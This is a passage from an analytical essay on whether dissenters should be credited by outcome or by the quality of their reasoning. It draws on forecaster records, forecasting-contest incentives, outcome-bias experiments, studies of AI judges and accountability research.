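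Denrell and Fang's conclusion is consistent with the calculation in which one vindication raised the chance that a dissenter was careful from 20% to 50%, though the two seem to conflict, because careless people can dissent more often than careful ones. Suppose the 1,000 dissents came from 100 careful people who dissented twice each and 100 careless people who dissented eight times each. A person picked at random from these 200 is 50% likely to be careful, but the person behind a randomly chosen dissent is only 20% likely to be. If that dissent proves right, the figure returns to 50%, where it was before the person dissented. If the careless people had dissented sixteen times each, only a third of the vindicated dissents would have come from careful people.

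*Predicting the Next Big Thing* also reports two laboratory experiments whose results are consistent with the model. According to the introduction to a Harvard Business Review interview with Denrell, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), observers in the laboratory remembered people who made wild but successful bets for their hits, although on average these people were the worst predictors. Personality seems to have had a lot to do with the wild predictions. Warwick Business School, where Denrell then worked, quotes him as saying they came from people who tolerated risk and didn't mind being non-conformist. People also need those qualities to dissent from a panel.

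### The Wall Street Journal forecasters

Denrell and Fang also tested the idea on professionals, using the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasts. About 50 economists gave predictions for the survey every six months (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*, Boston Globe). Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a result as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. They then compared each economist's record on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

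The economists in the survey who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of Hanmi Financial Group, came first in the survey for 2005, after placing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rounds. He was one of the few who had predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He had visited a California company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough, and concluded that people must have money to spend if they would pay so much for jeans. This is better evidence than Ruth's calendar, because demand for luxuries is related to inflation, but one manufacturer is a very small sample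 of the American economy.

Keohane opens with a more famous dissenter, the economist Nouriel Roubini, who told an International Monetary Fund audience in 2006 that the United States faced a housing bust and a bad recession. People dismissed him as a crank, then treated him as a prophet when he was proved right. Keohane lists some of his later predictions that were wrong. Roubini said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80. He also said that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. Keohane chose these misses to make a point, so they are no fairer a test of Roubini's judgement than a selection of his hits would be. Judging him would require scoring all of his forecasts against what other people were saying at the time.

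Denrell says in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" and that even two are probably a fluke. That can't hold for every kind of dissent, because in the archive a person with two independent vindications from two dissents was 80% likely to be careful. His claim could be true of forecasters whose bold calls are right about equally often whether or not they are skilled, or of people whose failed calls nobody has counted.

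The survey record is also short. Surveys every six months for three years give about seven rounds, and the most striking result concerns one analyst. In a hostile review on the blog Daily Speculations, the reviewer objects to the short period and to the way Denrell and Fang measured success with extreme forecasts. The reviewer reports a correlation of 0.53 between that measure and the average forecast error, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and suspects that the two are linked almost by construction. This suspicion has some force, because anyone who often strays from the average forecast will make large errors in years when the average is close to the truth. The result may therefore partly reflect how well the consensus did in those years. A longer record, with more years in which the consensus failed badly, might give a different result.

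Longer records are a reason not to judge a forecaster quickly, whether favourably or unfavourably. In 2002 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published its own study of the Journal's forecasters. A column in The Washington Times (2006) by one of them quotes the study's observation that forecasters with superior records tended to be those whose forecasts "covered a short period of time". The columnist took part from 1986 to 2000 as an unpaid hobby and rarely spent more than a few hours on his forecasts. Sohn did well again much later, when The Wall Street Journal congratulated him and four other economists on the forecasts they had made in January 2024. That doesn't prove he was skilled in 2005, but it would have been hasty to dismiss him after three surveys.

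The economists may also have had reasons to make bolder forecasts than they believed. Denrell says he used the Journal's inflation and interest-rate forecasts because these forecasters, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied the same panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004), start from research suggesting that professionals may gain from making forecasts more extreme than accuracy justifies. If so, some of the worst records could belong to people with good judgement who were seeking attention.

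Warwick Business School concludes that investors and the media should follow the little-known, conservative experts who picked the predictable numbers. That is poor advice for anyone looking for useful dissent. A forecaster who always repeats the consensus may have an excellent record, but a panel learns nothing by consulting her, and she would score zero if it measured how much more accurate she was than the consensus.

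### Contests that reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty when forecasters care about their own scores, but many care more about coming first. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who want a good score but also want to beat a rival. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

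*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest between two forecasters in which the better score wins the only prize. Suppose you think an event has an 80% chance and your rival says 90%. If you say 80%, you win only when the event doesn't happen, which you think has a 20% chance. If you say 95%, you win whenever it does happen, which you think has an 80% chance.

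The same incentive can produce dissent that even the dissenter doesn't believe. Suppose 20 forecasters say that a launch has a 10% chance of failing, and you privately agree. If you say so, you tie with all of them and have a 1 in 21 chance of the prize, or just under 5%. If you say 60%, you win alone whenever the launch fails, which is 10% of the time. Pretending to dissent roughly doubles your chance of winning, although it would worsen your score by 0.50 points on average if the organisers instead paid you by your Brier score against the consensus. Careers can work like this contest if employers and journalists remember only the person who predicted the disaster.

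Some contestants do play this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. He modelled each team's chance of winning and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. This was a sensible way to win, but it means his entry was not simply a statement of what he believed.

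Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a forecasting contest may be far from the best forecaster. Aldous simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors in judging probabilities ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won because they all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. The less accurate forecasters' answers were scattered around the true probabilities, and among so many forecasters, a few happened to err toward what actually occurred. When Aldous made even the best forecasters fairly inaccurate, good ones became more likely to win, though still less so than one might expect. He notes that his model treats everybody's errors as independent, whereas real forecasters look at much of the same evidence and tend to make similar errors.

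Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with fixed rules for picking one winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their intuition is that such a contest has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery instead, in which the organisers draw the winner at random and a better score brings a better chance of winning.

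Two forecasters can each start with a 50% chance of the prize and gain or lose half the difference between their squared errors. If the consensus says 10% and the dissenter says 60%, the dissenter's chance of winning is 82.5% when the event happens and 32.5% when it doesn't. Her average chance of winning is above 50% only if the event's true probability is above 35%, the same threshold as before. Exaggerating no longer helps her, because her report affects her chance of winning only through her own score. One lottery may easily pick the worse forecaster, so for contests with many unrelated events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%.

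Exaggeration may still help the group. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which forecasters share some public information and each hold some of their own. In that model, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. A simple average gives too much weight to the shared information, and forecasters trying to stand out give more weight to what only they know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can make good use of honest reports. But a panel that averages its members' estimates could benefit from a dissenter who overstates her case, even though the overstatement would spoil her record as a guide to her judgement.

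## Experiments on evaluators who know the outcome

Someone has to judge the dissenter's reasoning to assign a process label, and for old disputes that person usually knows the outcome. The comparison of labels on 1,000 invented dissents assumed that the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the outcomes. Experiments suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, but most of them concern doctors, gamblers and footballers, so applying them to dissent is an inference.

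### Two ways a result can distort a judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know a result, to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when you know everything the decider knew. Suppose the records show that the valve on Ruth's rocket had a 1 in 50 chance of sticking. A reviewer with hindsight bias feels that the danger must have looked more like 1 in 5. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 1 in 50 but still thinks worse of the vote to launch because the rocket broke up.

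The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked what probability someone who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. Baron and Hershey (1988) describe this result in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. To study outcome bias separately from hindsight bias, they told their subjects the exact probabilities of the outcomes.

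### The bypass operation

In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

Twenty students each rated 15 medical decisions, most of them in pairs that differed only in how they ended. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded students to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. On average, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%. The rating for a physician's decision to do a bypass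 fell from 0.85 to −0.05 when the patient died.

The other 46.4% of pairs were ties, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no but had taken it into account anyway, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings favoured success by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

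In a second experiment, 41 students also rated how much each argument for and against a decision mattered. When a physician's decision to operate turned out well, they gave more weight to the arguments for operating. They didn't do this when the patient had made the decision, but the outcome bias remained, so a shift of attention can explain only part of it.

The third experiment used gambles instead of medical decisions, so nobody could suspect that a doctor had noticed something extra. A man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave the choice to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on what he had missed, as taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This matters for dissent because a panel that overrules a dissenter never tries the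 dissenter's option, and people judge the advice by how much better or worse things would have gone if the panel had followed it.

In a fourth experiment, 29 students predicted how competent each physician would be in future. The instructions said that someone else performed the operation and that the physician knew nothing the students didn't. Baron and Hershey discarded the ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count. The remaining students still rated physicians 3.41 points higher after a success, on a scale where 50 meant an average American doctor and 100 the best. The difference is small, but it concerns whom to trust next, and the operation's outcome gave no information about that. One person who defended using outcomes wrote that a good one "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

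The last experiment comes closest to the case of rewarding Ruth over Colin. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making to imagine that a classmate was gambling for both of them. The classmate picks a deck to draw from, and a red card wins each of them $20. An ordinary deck is half red, while a mystery deck has an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate draws from the mystery deck, then switches to the ordinary one, and either wins both times or loses both times.

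Switching makes sense after a loss, since a black card suggests that the mystery deck is short of red ones. It is a mistake after a win, since a red card suggests the opposite. But when the classmate won twice, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. When the classmate lost twice, three became more willing and 12 less willing, even though the classmate had reasoned better than in the winning case.

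### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes relevant. They distinguish what only the decider knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. The result is in the second group, but it can be a clue to what the decider knew. If you learn only that a surgeon's patient died, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. The result is no longer a useful clue when you already have all the decider's information, as the students did.

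The technician with the trained ear is an example of a dissenter with unstated grounds, because the minutes contain her silly remark about the weather but not what she heard in the pump. If the pump fails, a reviewer can reasonably think it more likely that she was responding to a real fault. Ruth, however, explained her whole case, so the sticking valve doesn't make the calendar a better way to judge a rocket. Colin also stated his case in full, so his launch's success is no reason to mark down his reading of the test report.

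A generous reviewer can imagine hidden knowledge behind any dissent that proved right. Baron and Hershey suspect that some of their subjects may not have believed they had all the facts, and they count this doubt as a bias too unless the subjects had good reason for it. A reviewer who wants to credit unstated grounds should be able to say what they might have been and look for other signs of them, such as the technician's earlier calls or a note she made that morning. It also helps to ask whether the reviewer would have assumed the same hidden knowledge if the pump had run perfectly.

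People can also learn from results about the odds in a series of similar decisions. If a valve sticks on one rocket, the panel has a reason to worry about valves on the next. That lesson about valves would be just as useful if Ruth had not taken part.

### The replication

The famous finding from the bypass case came from only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the case online with 692 people, registering their predictions and analyses in advance. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings or repeat an earlier answer. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about the 8% risk, who made the decision and how the operation went.

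People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Dividing the difference of 1.36 by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings), which was about 1.25, gives a Cohen's *d* of about 1.1. When the patient had made the decision, *d* was 0.77. If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.1 would mean that a random person who read about the success had about a 78% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person who read about the failure, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

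For the same case, the original effects were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with their own, because the designs differ and they used only one of the original scenarios, which may have been especially powerful. The direction of the effect is still fairly certain.

People who said that the outcome should not count were biased by it too. The effect in this group was still 0.64, but the group had only 44 people and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 to 1.08, so it's hard to say how large the bias was.

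I would be more worried about everyone else.

Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some may have taken "the outcome" to mean the risk of death, which does matter. But if they meant the outcome itself, people hired to label old dissents might see nothing wrong with raising Ruth's score because of the valve.

No group in the replication read the case without learning the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. We therefore can't tell whether the greater danger is overrating Ruth or underrating Colin.

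### Coins and goalposts

People who rate a stranger's decision on a questionnaire have no money at stake, and they might be more careful if they did. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would You Pay for Transparently Useless Advice?*, had students bet on five coin tosses. Before each toss, a student could pay to see a prediction sealed in an envelope. Those who didn't pay could open it free afterwards and find out whether it had been right. By chance alone, about one student in 16 would see the first four predictions come true. Students became more willing to pay after a short run of correct predictions, although nobody can predict a fair coin.

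The technician's three correct calls are evidence of skill only because skill could have helped her make them. A pump can make a noise that indicates a problem, but the envelopes offered no such clue.

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) found a similar mistake among professionals. They compared football shots that hit the post and went in with shots that hit the post and stayed out, matching them by where the player had shot from. The two kinds of shot differ by centimetres, which is too little for a player to control. Evaluators gave higher ratings to players whose shots went in, and those players' managers also favoured them in later decisions.

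A player's rating for one match can reasonably include the value of a goal, much as a panel can be grateful for a useful objection without admiring the argument behind it. It is harder to defend a manager who uses the way the ball bounced to predict how well the player will do next week. Aiyer and colleagues cite related research showing that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

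### AI judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and a model could cheaply grade a large archive of dissent. A model judge might also give too much weight to a right conclusion. Researchers use the term "fallacy oversight" for one form of this error, overlooking faulty steps when the final answer is correct.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six language models of the time, acting as judges, noticed broken reasoning behind a correct conclusion. The test used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one of them clearer and better organised. Another model then rewrote the better answer, replacing its reasoning with nonsense but keeping its conclusion. A good judge should now prefer the other answer. The judges changed their verdicts in 91.7% to 98.5% of cases, so they missed the broken reasoning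 in at most about 8%.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran the test on newer models. They also sent each original question twice so that they could subtract the verdicts that change by chance. After this correction, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35 of every 100 flaws, while GPT-4o, from 2024, overlooked one. Five judges from 2026 overlooked between two (Claude Haiku 5.5) and ten (Gemini 3.8 Flash), which was much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but no better than GPT-4o.

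The flaws were also very easy to spot. One answer uses unicorn horns to calculate the price of a magazine, then subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale to get the price of a pen. A judge that notices this would probably notice Ruth's calendar, but it might still miss an engineer's confident but false claim that the supplier had changed an alloy.

Both answers in each pair were correct, so the test is like asking a judge to choose between Ruth and somebody who was right for good reasons. It doesn't show whether a judge would rate Ruth's argument more highly after learning about the valve. To find that out, researchers could do what neither study did and give a model the same dissent three times, once saying that the launch failed, once saying that it succeeded, and once without saying what happened.

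*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* is more encouraging about judges in general.

In that 2025 paper, models that reasoned before giving a verdict seemed better at ignoring superficial cues such as the length or order of the answers. But the paper's list of biases doesn't include knowing the outcome, and reasoning first might not help with that, because people can think carefully about a decision and still have its outcome in mind.

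### Hiding the result

There is little reason to rely on the simplest remedy, which is to tell evaluators to ignore the outcome. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments already agreed that the outcome was irrelevant, yet it affected their evaluations. Instructions can fail with machines too. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard the order of the answers, but all eight of the typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, still changed verdicts when the answers swapped places.

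Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a bad result from the decider's point of view at the time, though they didn't test this. Aiyer and colleagues report some evidence for a similar idea, a 2016 finding by Sezer and others that outcome bias shrank when evaluators' attention was drawn to the decider's intentions before they gave a rating. A reviewer of dissent could write down what the dissenter knew and was trying to prevent before considering what happened. This should help, although the reviewer would still know the outcome.

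Outcome-blind review keeps the outcome from the reviewer. The experiments above didn't test it as a remedy, but the case for it is mostly logical, since a reviewer can't favour a result she doesn't know. In the archive of 1,000 dissents, the combined label's precision fell from 80% to 62% when knowing the results made the reviewer more lenient, but only with careless dissents.

Suppose instead that knowing the outcome makes her more generous to everyone who was right, and she passes 95% of the 80 careful dissents that proved right and 50% of the 80 careless ones. The combined label then credits 76 careful dissents and 40 careless ones, so its precision still falls from 80% to about 66%. Compared with a blind reviewer, she credits 12 more careful dissents but also 24 more careless ones. The pass rates are invented, but the reason for the loss is general. Every dissent that can receive the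 combined label has already proved right, so knowing the outcome can't help her tell careful dissents from careless ones and can only make her less strict with both.

Hiding a result is hard because a reviewer may recognise a famous case, and a language model may have read about it in training. Removing names and dates helps, but an account written after the event can still reveal the result through the details its author chose to include. Somebody writing up Ruth's meeting after the accident would probably mention the valve in the first paragraph. The safest material is what people wrote before anyone knew the result.

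Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still be swayed by other people's opinions or the dissenter's tone. A record of dissent usually shows that everyone else disagreed, and Lukassen and colleagues found that claiming a majority favored the worse answer changed between one and six verdicts in every 100 beyond chance among the 2026 language-model judges, and up to 27 among the typed decision models. Tone had a much larger effect on the 2026 judges. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29 to 38 verdicts in every 100, mostly against the emotional version, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. A dissenter who has been ignored repeatedly may well sound angry, and a reviewer could remove the anger from the record along with the outcome.

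The one real drawback of blind review is that it discards fair evidence along with unfair evidence. The reviewer would fail the technician for her remark about the weather and never learn that the pump had failed. One solution is to review in two steps. The reviewer first marks the stated reasoning without knowing the outcome, and nobody may change that mark afterwards. She then learns the outcome and records separately whether the dissenter might have known something the minutes left out. The technician would get a low mark for her argument and a note suggesting that somebody check her earlier calls.

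## Experiments on people scored by results or by method

If a panel announces that it will mark future objections by how they turn out, or by how well the objector argued, its members may start to think and speak differently. Psychologists study such effects under the name of accountability. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on the subject, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's complaint that laboratory experiments tend to create a "social vacuum", in which people needn't worry what anyone else will think of their decisions. Tetlock has done a lot to address this problem, and he is an author of many of the studies below, so they are less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number.

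People under outcome accountability answer only for their results, while people under process accountability answer only for how they reached a judgement. A panel that announced an outcome label or a process label in advance would be setting up one of these systems. Hybrid accountability adds together separate marks for outcome and process. If the two count equally, Ruth gets half marks because the rocket broke up and Colin gets half marks because he read the test report properly, whereas the combined label gives both of them nothing.

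The participants in these experiments invested money, made judgements from clues or forecast world events. None of them were scored for dissenting, so any conclusion about a dissenter on a panel is an inference from their behaviour.

### The case for scoring the method

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more, partly because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, describes a 1992 study in which Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested six ways of discouraging this. Simonson and Staw told some decision makers that they would be evaluated on how well they went about deciding, and others that they would be evaluated on how effective their first investment proved. After bad news about the investment, being judged on process reduced the amount people put in, while being judged on outcome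 made them more committed. Pala and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep investing in failing projects to justify themselves.

Colin could make the same mistake. Suppose somebody finds the loose clamp the day before the launch. Colin ought to withdraw his objection, but if the panel will judge him by whether it was right, he has a motive to insist that the bearings are bad anyway. A panel that judged his reasoning could credit him for changing his mind.

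The finding has not replicated well, though. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated the experiment with materials and a procedure as close to the original as possible, and did not find the original effects. They tried again with more participants and stronger accountability instructions, and still did not find them. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

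Other early evidence concerned calibration. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge the attitudes of others. Those who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities, according to a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that demanding results doesn't tell people how to get them, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. But they also found that people under process accountability used irrelevant information more often. So a panel that insists on a full justification may get one padded with irrelevant details.

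The benefit also seems to depend on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. In an elemental task, each clue counts separately, so people can weigh them one at a time and add them up. In a configural task, the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Process accountability consistently led to better performance than outcome accountability on the elemental tasks, but this advantage did not extend to the configural ones. Patil and colleagues write in their review that outcome accountability improves performance on configural tasks, a stronger claim than de Langhe and colleagues make in their summary.

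Colin's problem is close to elemental, since the cracked bearings count against the launch whatever the other evidence is. The technician's problem is closer to configural. A rattle might mean nothing in a cold pump and a great deal in a warm one, and she recognises the combination from pumps she has heard before. Justifying herself step by step might not help her, and might even hinder her.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested this worry in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017). They thought process accountability might push people away from recalling similar past cases and towards applying rules, which would hurt them on tasks where memory works better. They found that having to justify the process changed neither people's accuracy nor their strategy. So a demand for reasons might not make the technician's ear less reliable,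 but it wouldn't make her remark about the weather a good argument.

Answering for a method may also change how people react to their own luck. Markman and Tetlock studied investments that nearly went the other way. People who answered for their process were less satisfied with their decisions than people who answered only for results when they had won but nearly lost, and they put less money into investments that had nearly failed. A dissenter who was only narrowly proved right might similarly treat her success as a warning. That would help with the problem Otto described, in which someone who succeeds by dumb luck repeats the bad decision. But people who answered for their process were also more pleased with themselves when they had lost but nearly won, and coming close can be as much a matter of luck as winning, as it was for the footballers whose shots hit the post.

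### What the laboratories left out

Patil and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability had to explain themselves to evaluators without knowing what those evaluators considered a good method. Their safest course was to look at the question from several sides and reason in a way that almost anybody would accept. People under outcome accountability often knew the standard, such as how closely their answers matched the predictions of a statistical model.

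Most organisations have approved methods that their employees know. An employee can satisfy evaluators, and defend herself afterwards, by following the method even when it is faulty. On a launch panel, the approved method might be to trust a part with a good flight record. Colin argued against relying on the record, so a grader who scored reasoning by whether it followed the approved method would mark him down and give full marks to the people who overruled him.

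Tetlock says in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. To help, accountability should make people answerable to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, without pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Otherwise, people may simply adopt the audience's opinion. A dissenter knows what the panel thinks, and if the panel will also grade her reasoning, she may keep quiet. It would help to have outsiders whose views she doesn't know do the grading.

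Patil and colleagues' other reason is that process accountability may have done well in the laboratory partly because it came with more respect. Experimenters usually told people under process accountability that somebody would interview them about how they had decided, which implies that their thinking is worth hearing. People under outcome accountability often got no interview, only a bonus if they did well. Small changes in wording can also affect the tone. A request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds more curious and less accusatory than an order to defend your views. Patil and colleagues think this explanation is plausible but don't claim to have shown it.

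They also write that political partisans tend to want people they distrust held strictly accountable for results, and people they trust held accountable for process, which allows for bad luck. A panel could easily do the same with dissent. It might excuse a loyal colleague's failed objection because he had reasoned carefully, but give a troublesome colleague no credit until events proved her right.

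### Following a rule too closely or not closely enough

People who know the approved rule may stick to it after it stops working or abandon it while it still works. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied both mistakes with a multiple-cue probability-learning task. In such tasks, people repeatedly predict a result from several clues and find out what happened each time. Chance also affects the result, so even the best rule is sometimes wrong. Process accountability encouraged people to conform too much, and outcome accountability encouraged them to deviate too much.

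Each mistake lowers accuracy, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a prescribed rule is right 70% of the time and nobody has anything better. Someone who tries to catch the exceptions, but can only guess when they will come, might depart from the rule on a random 30% of occasions. She will then be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If conditions change so that the rule is right only 40% of the time, doing the opposite would be right 60% of the time, but a person who keeps following the rule because the evaluators check for it will be right only 40% of the time.

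The guesser who departs from a good rule loses accuracy, but on 9% of occasions (0.3 × 0.3) she breaks the rule and turns out to be right.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers ran two more studies on how group norms change these effects. Self-focused norms reduced the excessive conformity that process accountability tends to produce, and other-focused norms reduced the excessive deviation that outcome accountability tends to produce. They conclude that any advantage of process accountability depends on the group's norms, how well the prescribed rules work and how much chance affects the result.

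In her doctoral dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, Patil (2014) reports a similar pattern for cultural values. In two laboratory experiments, combining individualist values with process accountability, or collectivist values with outcome accountability, helped people avoid both kinds of error. She argues that mixed signals make people think more flexibly, whereas people whose values and incentives align settle into a habit of conforming or deviating.

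The dissertation also includes a field study, in which supervisors who worked with collectivist values and process accountability preferred employees who conformed, while those who worked with individualist values and outcome accountability preferred employees who deviated. Supervisors with the other two combinations had no discernible preference. A close-knit launch team that grades its members' reasoning may therefore be unintentionally hard on dissenters.

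However, people can disagree with their colleagues without breaking a rule. Suppose everyone else on the panel wants to skip an item on the safety checklist and one member insists on doing it. Process accountability might make him bolder, because he could expect good marks for following the approved procedure even if the item turned out not to matter.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

A much larger experiment ran long enough to test whether people learned. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and could change their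 forecasts until a question closed.

The forecasters in the main comparison first took a 90-minute online course. Among other things, it taught them to find comparable past events and check how often each outcome had occurred, to revise forecasts as news came in, and to review their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. They told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible by whatever method they liked. They told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

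The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on forecasters' behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched three earlier years of the tournament for habits that correlated with accuracy. They chose four: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links they included in each written justification, how many news links they clicked on and how many longer comments they wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits it counted, so they could not easily game it.

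The other half came from trained forecasters who were not competing with the people they rated. On average, about 11 of them rated each justification from one to five for how useful it was and how well it applied the training. They did not see the writer's name or probability. They were also using the justifications to revise their own forecasts, so the questions were still open and nobody had to hide the outcomes from them.

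Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated the average's Brier score, on which lower scores are better. They also recorded how often raters changed a forecast after reading a comment.

| Group | What counted | Brier score of the average forecast | Comment readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
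| Process | Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group had a real but modest advantage. On yes-or-no questions, always giving the correct answer a probability of 63% would score about 0.28, always giving it 59% would score about 0.33, and always giving it 50% would score 0.50.

The difference was smaller still among individuals, with the process group's Brier scores worse than the outcome group's by only 0.018 on average. When Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between forecast and result, without squaring it, the average difference was not statistically significant. Individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups did about equally well.

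Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected the process group to do better at first, because standard practices protect beginners from common mistakes, and to fall behind once the outcome group had learned from trial and error. They were right about the later questions but not the early ones. They also cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

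The gap was larger between the group averages than between individuals, which is odd. For any question, the squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus a measure of how widely their forecasts were spread. If the group and individual figures are comparable, more than half of the outcome group's advantage came from its members disagreeing more, so that more of their errors cancelled out. You would expect this if process accountability encourages conformity. But the two analyses treated the data differently, so this is only a possible explanation and would need to be tested.

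A group with no accountability scored 0.41, much worse than the others, but Chang and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Its forecasters came from a separate pool, recruited through press coverage with fewer entry requirements, and received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor score, since trained and untrained forecasters under outcome accountability scored 0.28 and 0.27. The two pools may have attracted different people.

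Forecasters were randomly assigned to the outcome and process groups, but the groups differed in more than what they were held accountable for. Forecasters in the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those in the process group learned how their questions had turned out, but they received process scores once a month and got no breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. Quicker feedback on accuracy may account for some of the difference in results. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed feedback might have helped the process group, and that they could test only one version of each system.

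### Whether good written reasoning goes with accuracy

A process label on dissent would usually depend on what the dissenter wrote or said, so it matters whether people who give good reasons also tend to be right. In the tournament they did, at least by one measure. Forecasters could tag their comments with the guidelines they had used, and in all three groups those who reported using more guidelines were more accurate. The habits that made up the process score, including putting links in written justifications, had also been associated with accuracy in earlier years.

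Yet the group rewarded for good process was the least accurate of the three. Both findings can be true, because careful people may cite sources they have read, but rewarding people for citing sources doesn't necessarily make them careful. Similarly, a launch panel that scored memos by length because its best judges wrote long ones would mainly get longer memos.

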